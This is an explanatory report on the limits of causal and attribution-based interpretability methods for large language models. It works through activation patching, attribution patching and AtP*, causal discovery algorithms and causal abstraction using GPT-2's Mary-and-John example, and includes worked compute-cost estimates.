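# Limits of causal and attribution-based explanation methods in large machine-learning models

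## What do causal, attribution and attention-based explanations each try to show?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on a large body of text. No engineer chooses these numbers, and inspecting them does not reveal why the model gave one answer rather than another, so researchers have developed methods to explain its behaviour. Some methods change a part of the network and measure what happens to the output. Others divide the credit for an answer among the words of the prompt or the documents in the training data, or draw a graph of what influences what. Most of these methods were developed on small networks, and researchers disagree about how well they work on the largest ones.

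### The model and the example

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running sum, in which each layer computes something from the current sum at each token and adds the result back. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

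Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward neurons, which work on one token at a time. At each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the running sum. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the sum. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into an output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

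The example throughout is the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes such sentences. They measured its performance by subtracting its output score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. But whether the model counts as getting a sentence right depends on the choice of score. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model on this task, presumably because "Mary" there has to beat every other word and not only "John".

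### Five questions about one sentence

Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The simplest version, which Bau Lab's interpretability course teaches in *Week 7*, deletes or masks one word at a time and records how much the probability of "Mary" falls. The second "John" would probably score high, since it shows which name to leave out. But the scores don't show what the network did with the words.

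Activation patching tries to show which components of a network mattered for its output. A component is any part of the network whose effect a researcher can study separately, such as an attention head, a neuron or a whole layer. Its activation is the value or vector it computes on a given input. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with the one from another prompt and measures the change in the output.

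Training-data attribution scores training examples, rather than parts of the prompt, by how much each contributed to an output. For the output "Mary", the relevant examples might be thousands of stories in which one of two named people hands something to the other. Strictly speaking, a story's contribution is how much the model's score for "Mary" would differ if the model had trained without that story.

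Causal discovery infers a graph of causes and effects among variables from observations, interventions or both. In the example, the variables might be the activations of the 144 heads. Engineers already know how the heads are connected, but a connection between two heads does not show that relevant information passes between them when the model processes this sentence.

Attention-based explanations try to show which tokens each attention head draws on. An attention map is a table of the weights that a head gives, at each token, to that token and others. The head computes these weights by comparing vectors and scaling the results to sum to one. Wang and colleagues found three heads, which they called name movers, that at the end of the sentence place an average weight of 0.59 on the right name.

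*Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations of a single prediction from explanations of a model's inner workings. Input attribution is the first kind and activation patching is the second. People use attention maps for both, so a claim that a map explains an answer may leave unclear which kind of explanation is meant.

### Activation patching, step by step

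The method needs a contrast prompt, a second input that differs from the first in one controlled respect and supplies the replacement activations. In the example, it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer should be "John".

1. Run the model on the contrast prompt and save its activations. One run of the model on an input is a forward pass.
2. Run the model on the original sentence and note the score, here the output score for "Mary" minus that for "John".
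3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite the activation of the chosen component with the saved one. Everything after that component recomputes as usual.
4. Subtract:

effect = score after replacement − score before

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) express the same quantity in *AtP* as *L*(*M*(*x* | do(*n* ← *n*(*x′*)))) − *L*(*M*(*x*)). Here *M* is the model, *L* the score, *x* the original prompt, *x′* the contrast prompt and *n* the component, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the component's value directly. To get a general result, they average this difference over many pairs of prompts.

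Wang and colleagues, for example, replaced the outputs of four heads together with values from several kinds of contrast prompt. The average score before replacement was 3.55.

| Contrast prompt | What differs about the giver | Score after replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave … | Name and place in the sentence | −3.16 | −6.71 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave … | Place only | −0.99 | −4.54 |
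| When John and Mary …, Mary gave … | Name only | 1.77 | −1.78 |

Four of the model's 144 heads are enough to turn its preference from "Mary" to "John". In the middle row, the right answer to the contrast prompt is still "Mary", yet its activations push the model towards "John". Wang and colleagues interpret these heads as mainly passing on the position where the giver's name first appeared, so that later heads avoid that position. Because the giver comes first in the contrast prompt, its activations would lead the model to avoid the first name in the original sentence, which is "Mary".

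The table also shows that the effects of patching the same heads on the same sentence differ almost fourfold depending on the contrast prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain more generally that a patching result concerns only the difference between the two prompts. All the prompts above contain two names and a gift, so a head that detects that a name should come next would compute much the same thing on each of them, and patching would miss it. Finding such a head requires a contrast prompt where the next word should not be a name.

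The procedure above breaks a working run to test whether a component is necessary. The reverse procedure starts from the contrast prompt and restores a single activation from the original, to test whether that activation is sufficient to bring "Mary" back. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to explain why the two tests can disagree. Suppose a component C produces the right output only when A and B both carry the right values. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A in a working run ruins the output. If either A or B is enough, breaking one does nothing and restoring one works. In the first case, A carries relevant information even though restoring it alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, is therefore too quick to treat an unchanged output after restoration as a sign that the relevant information was encoded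 elsewhere.

### Observing, intervening and estimating

An attention map is an observation. So is the correlation (above 0.81) that Wang and colleagues found between how much weight a name mover head placed on a name and how strongly the head's output favoured that name. This correlation is good reason to suspect that the heads copy names to the output. It can't establish that the model's answer depends on them, because a later layer might not use what they add, or might cancel it. Activation patching tests this dependence by changing the heads and measuring the effect on the answer.

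Between the two lies a calculation. A gradient states how fast the score would change if an activation moved slightly from its present value. One backward pass, a computation that works back from the output score through the network, yields the gradients for all activations at once. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a quick substitute for activation patching, uses them to estimate the effect of a replacement without making it:

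estimated effect = (contrast activation − original activation) · gradient of the score

When the activation is a vector, the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. For a given pair of prompts, two forward passes and one backward pass produce estimates for every component. Each estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. If the rate varies, the estimate can be badly wrong, and the error can't be detected from the estimate alone.

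Input attribution can intervene on the input, for example by deleting "John" from the prompt, or estimate the effect of an intervention, for example by taking a gradient at "John". Bau Lab's warning that attribution shows correlation and not causation is therefore too broad if taken literally. But Bau Lab is right to advise changing the word that scored high and checking that the output changes with it.

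### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the example contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, the four heads in the table above pass that information to the end of the sentence, and the name movers copy the other name. To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of heads outside it with their averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. The score fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance.

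They call this property faithfulness. From here on, this report uses the word more broadly, for how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it looks to a person. In *Towards Transparent AI*, a survey of explanation methods for language models, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) see tension between faithfulness and plausibility as a familiar problem that language models make worse. A display that highlights the second "John" will convince most readers because they would have used that word themselves, whether or not the model did. More than one explanation can also score well on a faithfulness test. A simpler circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than their main circuit, but it was easier to show that the simpler circuit left out parts the model uses.

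### What "only for small models" can mean

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, though many papers give 117 million, a miscount that OpenAI later corrected. Elhage and colleagues began with simpler models, which had at most two layers and no feed-forward neurons. Kramár and colleagues give Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, as an example of a network where testing every neuron takes too much computation. Chinchilla is more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, and some later models have more than a trillion parameters. Wang and colleagues listed the gap between GPT-2 small and the leading models of 2022 as one limitation of their work.

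This leads to a common claim that causal and attribution methods are suited only to small models. Palikhe and colleagues write that the scale and broad abilities of language models make it difficult to apply older attribution methods to them directly. However, their own table of methods includes input attribution on LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small. The common claim covers three different complaints.

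A method may be impossible to run, even on a small model, because the number of steps grows too fast for any available computing power. To check that their circuit left nothing out, Wang and colleagues would have had to remove every possible subset of it. The circuit's 26 attention heads alone have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample instead.

**The method can be run only approximately.** Nanda considers activation patching manageable on small models or for coarse pieces of a network, but impractical for single neurons in large models. A researcher with a large model can test whole layers, or estimate the effects with gradients and measure only the most promising ones. Both approaches give a result, but testing whole layers gives less detail, and the gradient estimates have errors that someone has to check.

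**The result of activation patching is hard to trust because it depends on how the input is altered.** Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the search for important heads in GPT-2 small, altering the second mention of the giver either by swapping in the other name or by adding random noise to the token's vector. Using the probability of the right name as the score, they found three of the four heads in the table above with the swap, but neither of the two heads that detect a repeated name. With noise, they found two of the four and one of the two. Both experiments were exact and took little compute on a small model, so more computing power would not have shown which list of heads to believe. Zhang and Nanda recommend the swap because they suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur on ordinary text.

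## Why is it hard to discover a causal graph of a large network?

Activation patching tests components a researcher has already chosen, whereas causal discovery is meant to recover the whole graph. Statisticians developed causal discovery for fields such as medicine and economics, where experiments are often expensive or unethical and most data are observational.

### Finding a graph from data

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In the circuit that completes the sentence with "Mary", three such variables are D, how strongly the early heads signal that a name occurs twice; P, how strongly the four heads patched earlier pass on where that name first appeared; and N, how strongly the name movers favour "Mary". According to Wang and colleagues, the graph is D → P → N. How much of this graph could someone recover from only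 a table of the three values over thousands of sentences?

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, begins with a link between every pair of variables. It deletes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either overall or among cases where certain other variables have the same value. In the table, D and N rise and fall together, but among sentences with the same P, knowing D does not help predict N. PC therefore deletes the link between D and N and keeps the other two.

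The directions are harder to recover. A graph with both arrows reversed would produce the same pattern in the data, and so would one in which P drives both D and N. The data would look different only if D and N both drove P, because D and N would then be unrelated overall but related among sentences with the same P. PC therefore returns a class of graphs that imply the same independences, and leaves some links without a direction (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020, *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*).

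PC also assumes that the table contains every common cause of its variables. If sentence length influenced both D and N and nobody recorded it, PC could keep a link between them that does not exist. The fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm drops this assumption. It labels each link "causes", "shares a hidden cause with" or "could be either", and if the data can't rule out hidden causes, much of the graph may end up as "could be either".

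Both algorithms treat independence in the data as a sign that a link is missing, so they can miss a real link when one variable affects another along two routes that cancel out. This can happen in a transformer, where a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added to the running sum. Statisticians call the assumption that no such cancellation occurs "faithfulness", which is a different concept from an explanation's faithfulness to a model.

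Score-based search gives each candidate graph a score for how well it fits the data, subtracts a penalty for every arrow, and looks for the best total. With three variables, each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which makes 27 combinations. Two of these are loops, which aren't allowed, so 25 graphs remain. With ten variables there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. That is too many to score individually, so programs usually change one arrow at a time for as long as the score improves. They may stop at a graph that no single change can improve, even though a better one exists.

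Chickering, Heckerman and Meek proved in 2004 that finding the best-scoring graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Their proof holds even if an oracle answers every independence question correctly, so more data would not remove the difficulty. PC does not score graphs, but it can require too many independence tests to finish in a reasonable time. For each pair among GPT-2 small's 144 heads, it could hold fixed any subset of the other 142, and there are more than 10⁴² such subsets. Small subsets are enough if each variable has only a few neighbours, and researchers often limit the subset size.

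### Why neurons make poor variables

GPT-2 small has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and the largest models have millions. A causal graph is hard to discover partly because of this scale and partly because activations lack the randomness that independence tests rely on. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the same prompt produces the same activations every time. All the variation in the data therefore comes from the choice of prompts.

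Suppose that D determined P. P would then be constant among sentences with the same D, so it could not vary with N. PC would therefore classify P and N as independent given D and delete the link between them, even though P affects N. Real heads draw on more than one earlier component, but the running sums after any layer together determine everything the network computes afterward. Sani and colleagues exclude variables that determine one another from their method and warn that such variables cause problems for most discovery algorithms.

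A graph of neurons would also be hard to interpret. A neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts, and the network may represent a single concept as a pattern across many neurons, so an arrow between two neurons may not correspond to anything a person could name.

Besides, engineers already know how a transformer's components are connected. Because of the running sum, nearly every component can influence every later one, so a complete causal graph would contain almost every arrow that the order of the layers allows. That graph would be correct but would explain very little. The order of the layers also fixes the direction of each arrow, which PC often cannot determine. Researchers want to know which few paths matter for a given behaviour, and which variables would make those paths understandable. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, so there are about 10²⁸⁶¹ ways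 to choose which of those connections matter.

### A handful of variables that people recognise

Some researchers have run causal discovery on variables other than neurons, using either the tokens of a sentence, with attention weights as the data, or input features that a person would recognise. Sani and colleagues used such features to study image classifiers. They recorded which features each picture had and the network's output, then ran FCI on the resulting table without looking inside the network.

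The researchers first tested FCI on a classifier they knew relied only on horizontal and vertical bars, though the pictures also contained circles and triangles. They deliberately left the horizontal bar out of the table. FCI correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause of the classifier's answer and the triangle as only sharing a hidden cause with it. A method that ranks features by correlation would have listed the triangle as important.

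Sani and colleagues used bird photographs labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes each. They merged these into 26, and still had to limit FCI, the causal discovery algorithm, to holding at most four variables fixed at a time. Across 50 resampled versions of the data, size, eye colour and bill shape were the most stable possible causes of the classifier's predictions, although a figure caption in the same paper lists wing shape and wing pattern instead. The amount of computation depends on the 26 attributes and not on the size of the network, so the method should work just as well on a much larger classifier, but it can find only causes that somebody has annotated.

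*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models, including Google's commercial Gemini 2 Flash. In one task, the model under study diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from patients' descriptions. The same model also proposes concepts that separate the diagnoses, such as fever and facial pressure, and labels which diseases each concept supports in each description. A concept can support any of eight combinations of the three diseases, so five concepts have 32,768 possible joint states. The 1,448 descriptions can cover only a small part of them.

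To fill the gaps, the model rewrites the texts in 11 rounds, trying to change every concept in turn in each round. A rewrite counts only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. A discovery algorithm that permits loops then draws a graph over the four or five concepts and the diagnosis.

Nobody knows the true graph, so Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues tested whether the direct causes in their graph predict the model's answer better than other sets of concepts. The direct causes predicted 67% of Gemini's diagnoses correctly, compared with an average of 61% for sets that left out at least one of them and 33% for guessing. The graph seems to identify useful predictors, but a good predictor need not be a cause, and the supposed causes failed to predict a third of Gemini's diagnoses. The concepts' values also come from separate prompts in which the model annotates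 the text, and it may never form those judgements when it is only asked for a diagnosis.

In another task, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had models choose the better of two responses to a question. Swapping the order of the responses changed the choice in more than 30% of cases. They presented every pair in both orders so that position would not distort the graph. This is sensible, but it means that a graph built from a short list of concepts like clarity and practicality leaves out response order, which strongly affects the models' choices.

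### Pruning the graph that engineers already have

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the network's own components as variables and automated the search for the connections that a behaviour needs. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works back towards the input. It patches one connection at a time and measures how far the model's predictions move from those of the intact model. It deletes the connection permanently if

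*D*(full model ‖ graph without the connection) − *D*(full model ‖ current graph) < *τ*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. The researcher sets the threshold *τ*, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had identified.

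ACDC tests each connection once instead of testing every subset, and it never restores a connection it has deleted. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, ACDC will delete the connection it tests first and keep the second, which is then necessary. The resulting circuit would not show that the model had a backup. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing changed the result. The result also depended on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with values from contrast prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. Researchers could not check the result this way on a model whose circuit is unknown.

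Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the need for shortcuts. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed many versions of the circuit discovery problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention. They proved that many versions are intractable, and that several remain so even when an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions have efficient algorithms. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can be guaranteed to find the best circuit in every network. These results concern the worst case, so a particular trained model may be easier.

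Yin and colleagues gave up interventions to save time. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations over many prompts and then predicts each component's activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it. It looks for the weights that minimise

‖*X* − *A*ᵀ*X*‖² + *λ*‖*A*‖₁

*X* is the table of activations, and *A* holds the weight of each component in the prediction of each later one. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values times a constant *λ*, and it pushes weak weights to exactly zero. The connections with nonzero weights form the circuit.

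These weights are causal effects only if the relations between components are linear, the table includes every common cause, and the errors behave like independent noise. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that all three conditions hold only approximately in a language model. The errors are mostly curvature that a straight line misses. Yin and colleagues therefore claim to recover only which components depend on which, not how strongly.

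A discovered causal graph can contain spurious connections. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to features of GPT-2 small found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much longer list of features. Only a few of these features are active at once, and each tends to respond to one concept. The resulting circuit contained an arrow from a feature for hunger or thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur together in text. Changing the hunger feature and observing the other one would have tested the arrow directly.

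On 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits, CircuitLasso took 16.3 seconds on average, while the most accurate gradient-based method that Yin and colleagues compared it with took 49.1. CircuitLasso made almost as few errors (3.16 wrong or missing connections per task against 2.98), but both methods missed many of the connections. The known circuits in 16 of the tasks have 3.3 connections on average, of which CircuitLasso missed 1.9 and the gradient-based method 1.65. Yin and colleagues also ran CircuitLasso on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, where it took 107 seconds and a patching-based method took 908, but in that test CircuitLasso only ranked the features of a single layer by how well they predicted the answer. They traced a circuit across layers only in GPT-2 small.

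### Testing a proposed algorithm

A researcher can propose a causal graph instead of searching for one. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system counts as carrying out a simpler algorithm. To apply it, the researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables and tests whether something in the network plays the role of each. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. They asked Alpaca to say yes if an amount of money lay between two prices and no otherwise, and it answered correctly 85% of the time.

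One algorithm for this task first checks whether the amount is above the lower price. Suppose one prompt asks whether $5.00 lies between $2.00 and $7.00, and another asks whether $3.00 lies between $4.00 and $9.00. The check succeeds on the first prompt and fails on the second. Copying the failed result into the algorithm's run on the first prompt changes the algorithm's answer from yes to no. An interchange intervention does the same in Alpaca by patching the activations that supposedly hold the result of the check. If Alpaca's answer also changes to no, it matches the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two answers match. Activation patching alone doesn't include a prediction of each patch's effect, but here the algorithm provides one in advance.

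The hard part is finding the activations that hold the check, which may be a pattern across many neurons. At each token and layer, Alpaca has a vector of 4,096 numbers. Boundless DAS (the letters stand for "distributed alignment search") rotates this vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates it back:

new vector = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rb* + *m* ∘ *Rs*]

Here *b* is the vector from the first prompt, *s* is the vector from the second, *R* is the rotation, *m* is a list of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates to swap, and ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. Training adjusts *R* and *m*, but not Alpaca itself, until Alpaca's answers after the swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. *R* has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. In the earlier version of the method, researchers had to try different numbers of coordinates by hand. Learning *m* made the search practical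 at this size. In successful runs, a variable took up 5–10% of the vector.

Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers alone could not show which one it used. The accuracies below are the best they found across seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, and the last column gives the approximate baseline with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

| Algorithm | What the tested variable holds | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
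|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, plus whether it is below the upper price | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The mid-point between the two prices | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two prices as a single unit | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two boundary algorithms are well ahead of the others, and the gap is wider than it looks in the third column because their baseline is lower. The result also held on new prompts. A rotation that Wu and colleagues trained on one pair of prices scored 0.94 on that pair and 0.95 on a new one. Another still scored 0.83 when the instructions were to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

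Given Alpaca's size, this is good evidence that causal methods aren't limited to small models. But people still had to supply the four algorithms. Wu and colleagues point out that they can test only the algorithms they think of, and that even a perfect score would not show that an algorithm is the only correct description. Comparing prices has a few obvious solutions, but nobody has a similar list of candidate algorithms for how a model writes an essay or comes to refuse a request.

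### Can a learned alignment find something that isn't there?

Boundless DAS trains millions of parameters to fit a proposed algorithm to a network's activations, so a good fit may partly reflect the training. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping an activation's value along a learned direction can change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

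A simple example is a vector with two entries. The first holds the variable of interest but has no effect on later layers. The second can affect them but is always 0 on ordinary text. Suppose the vector is (0, 0) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another. Replacing the first vector's component along the diagonal with the second's turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). The second entry is no longer 0, so the output changes as though the model normally used the variable. If the researcher removes the first entry from the direction, the effect disappears, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda treat as the mark of an illusion. They found such cases in real language models, including on the sentences about Mary and John.

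Geiger, Potts and others from the group behind Boundless DAS replied in 2024 that this definition would also rule out explanations that most people would accept. They argued that the illusions seen in practice resulted from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda had trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the general criticism, but a researcher who finds a promising direction still has reason to check whether the swap creates activations that never occur normally.

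A more basic objection is that the result depends on which alignment maps are allowed. Boundless DAS allows only rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that arbitrarily flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task in language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

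Wu and colleagues had already run a similar control with rotations, on an untrained network with the same design as Alpaca. In its first layer, accuracy reached at most 69%, close to the 66% that always giving the more common answer would achieve. They could even train a rotation that pushed the network's output towards "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But accuracy fell to zero when they tested on altered prompts and on a second untrained network, which showed that the fit was accidental. They expect such accidental fits to be more common in very large models, which makes these tests more important there.

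Restricting the search to rotations assumes that the model stores each variable along straight directions in its activations. Wu and colleagues concede that they might miss a variable stored in a strongly non-linear way. A more flexible map could find it, but Sutter and colleagues' result implies that a perfect score with an unrestricted map would not be evidence that the network runs the algorithm.

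## What does it cost to test every component, and what does the gradient shortcut lose?

Activation patching, and any search built on it such as ACDC, reruns the model for every change it tests. Patching each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 forward passes, which one graphics card finishes in seconds. Whether the same approach is feasible on a large model depends on how finely the researcher divides the network.

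### The price of a full sweep

DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters in 80 layers, with 64 attention heads per layer and about 2.6 million feed-forward neurons in total. Each neuron computes an activation at every token. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 × 10⁹ such activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and testing each one requires its own forward pass.

A forward pass needs roughly two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter and token:

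2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 1,024 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

Multiplying by 2.7 × 10⁹ gives about 3.9 × 10²³ operations for a single pair of prompts. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, because the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ operations. One full sweep would therefore take about two thirds as many operations as training the model, and averaging over 100 prompt pairs would take the equivalent of 66 training runs.

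A program can avoid some of this work. Patching a neuron in layer 40 at token 500 changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, so the program can reuse the saved values there. On average it has to recompute half of the layers at half of the tokens, which cuts the work by a factor of about four. The sweep would still take a sixth as much compute as the training run.

Testing coarser units takes far less compute. The times below ignore that saving and assume hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, which requires a few current accelerators.

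| What the researcher patches in Chinchilla | Forward passes | Time per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer, at all tokens together | 80 | 11 seconds |
| A head, at all tokens together | 5,120 | 12 minutes |
| A neuron, at all tokens together | 2.6 million | 4 days |
| A head, at one token | 5.2 million | 9 days |
| A neuron, at one token | 2.7 billion | 12 years |

In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, working mostly with heads and layers. Exact interventions are therefore possible at that scale, but an exhaustive search at the finest level is not. Coarser tests also give less detailed results. For example, patching a head at all tokens together can show that the head matters without showing at which token.

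### One gradient for every component

Attribution patching estimates all 2.7 billion effects at once. Let *L*(*a*) be the output score as a function of one component's activation *a*, with everything after that component recomputed, and let *δ* be the contrast activation minus the original one. A Taylor expansion then gives

*L*(*a* + *δ*) − *L*(*a*) = *δ* · ∇*L*(*a*) + ½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + remainder

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate, which assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching drops the Hessian term and the remainder.

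The gradient shortcut needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. On the hardware in the table, this takes less than a second, compared with 12 years for testing every component.

Researchers usually rank components by their estimated effects, then patch the top ones to measure their exact effects. Underestimates do more harm than overestimates, because an overestimate wastes only one pass before patching reveals the error, while nobody patches a component that ranks near the bottom. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these underestimates.

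The first is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token it can attend to, and gives better matches more weight. With two tokens, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* is the first token's match score minus the second's. Suppose *z* is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the contrast prompt, and the output score rises by 2 for each unit of weight. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the exact effect is −1.76. But at *z* = 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025. Attribution patching applies that slope to the whole change in *z* and gives 2 × 0.0025 × (−8) ≈ −0.04, which is about 45 times too small.

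The second is cancellation. Suppose that patching a neuron directly lowers the score by 2.0, and later layers then raise it by 1.8, a form of self-repair. The exact effect is −0.2. If the gradient overstates the increase by only 10%, the estimate becomes −2.0 + 1.98 = −0.02, which is ten times too small.

### The repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP*, has one fix for each cause. When the patched component is a query or a key, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation that follows. In the example, it would multiply the true change in weight, −0.878, by 2 and get −1.76. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

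The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then averages the sizes of the results, ignoring their signs. Suppose the neuron above sits in a 12-layer model and a single later layer produces the whole reaction. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of size 2.0, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.02. The formula divides by 11, to make up for the neuron's own layer:

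(2.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.02) / 11 = 0.2

This matches the exact size only because of the numbers chosen here. GradDrop is meant to rank the neuron high enough for someone to measure it. It takes one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results, so Chinchilla would need 40 to 80 passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured the true effects by patching, then counted the forward passes each method needed to find the largest effects. In one test, the model had to name Spain as Barcelona's country, and the contrast prompt was about Beijing and China. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that didn't use gradients, including one that patched components in groups and then looked inside the groups with large effects. AtP* found important components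 that the plain version had ranked far too low, though these were a small minority.

For attention, most of the improvement came from the query and key repair. GradDrop worked best on three neurons whose effects had been badly underestimated. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so either several indirect effects cancelled one another or cancellation doesn't explain the error. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs. They recommend the plain method for neurons in that setting.

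These tests checked whether the methods rank components correctly. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effect sizes came to the true ones, and they say they cannot rule out different behaviour in the largest models.

Nobody can check a ranking against the truth when the truth would take 12 years to compute, so they also devised a statistical test for missed components. It patches random subsets of the components and, for each component *n*, calculates

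mean effect of subsets that contain *n* − mean effect of subsets that don't

If effects simply add up, this difference estimates the effect of *n* alone. A standard significance test then puts an upper limit, at 99% confidence for example, on the largest effect outside the shortlist. Interactions bias the estimate, but the bias shrinks as the subsets get smaller. Averaging over many prompt pairs also reduces the compute the test needs per pair, since each subset can use a different pair. The test is probably the most useful part of the work for very large models, because it gives some protection against misses without testing every component.

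### Adding the curvature back

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied the Hessian term and found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the shape of the patched component's own activation function. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than with no correction.

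The full Hessian is far too large to store for a big model, but the correction needs only its product with *δ*. A program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with *δ*, and differentiates the result, which requires one more backward pass.

The correction assumes that *δ* is small enough for a curve fitted at the original activation to describe the whole move. For the saturated head above, it changes the estimate only from −0.04 to about −0.20, while the exact effect is −1.76. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the move into *K* equal steps and recompute the slope and curvature at each one, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/*K*². With five steps, the estimate for the saturated head is −1.84.

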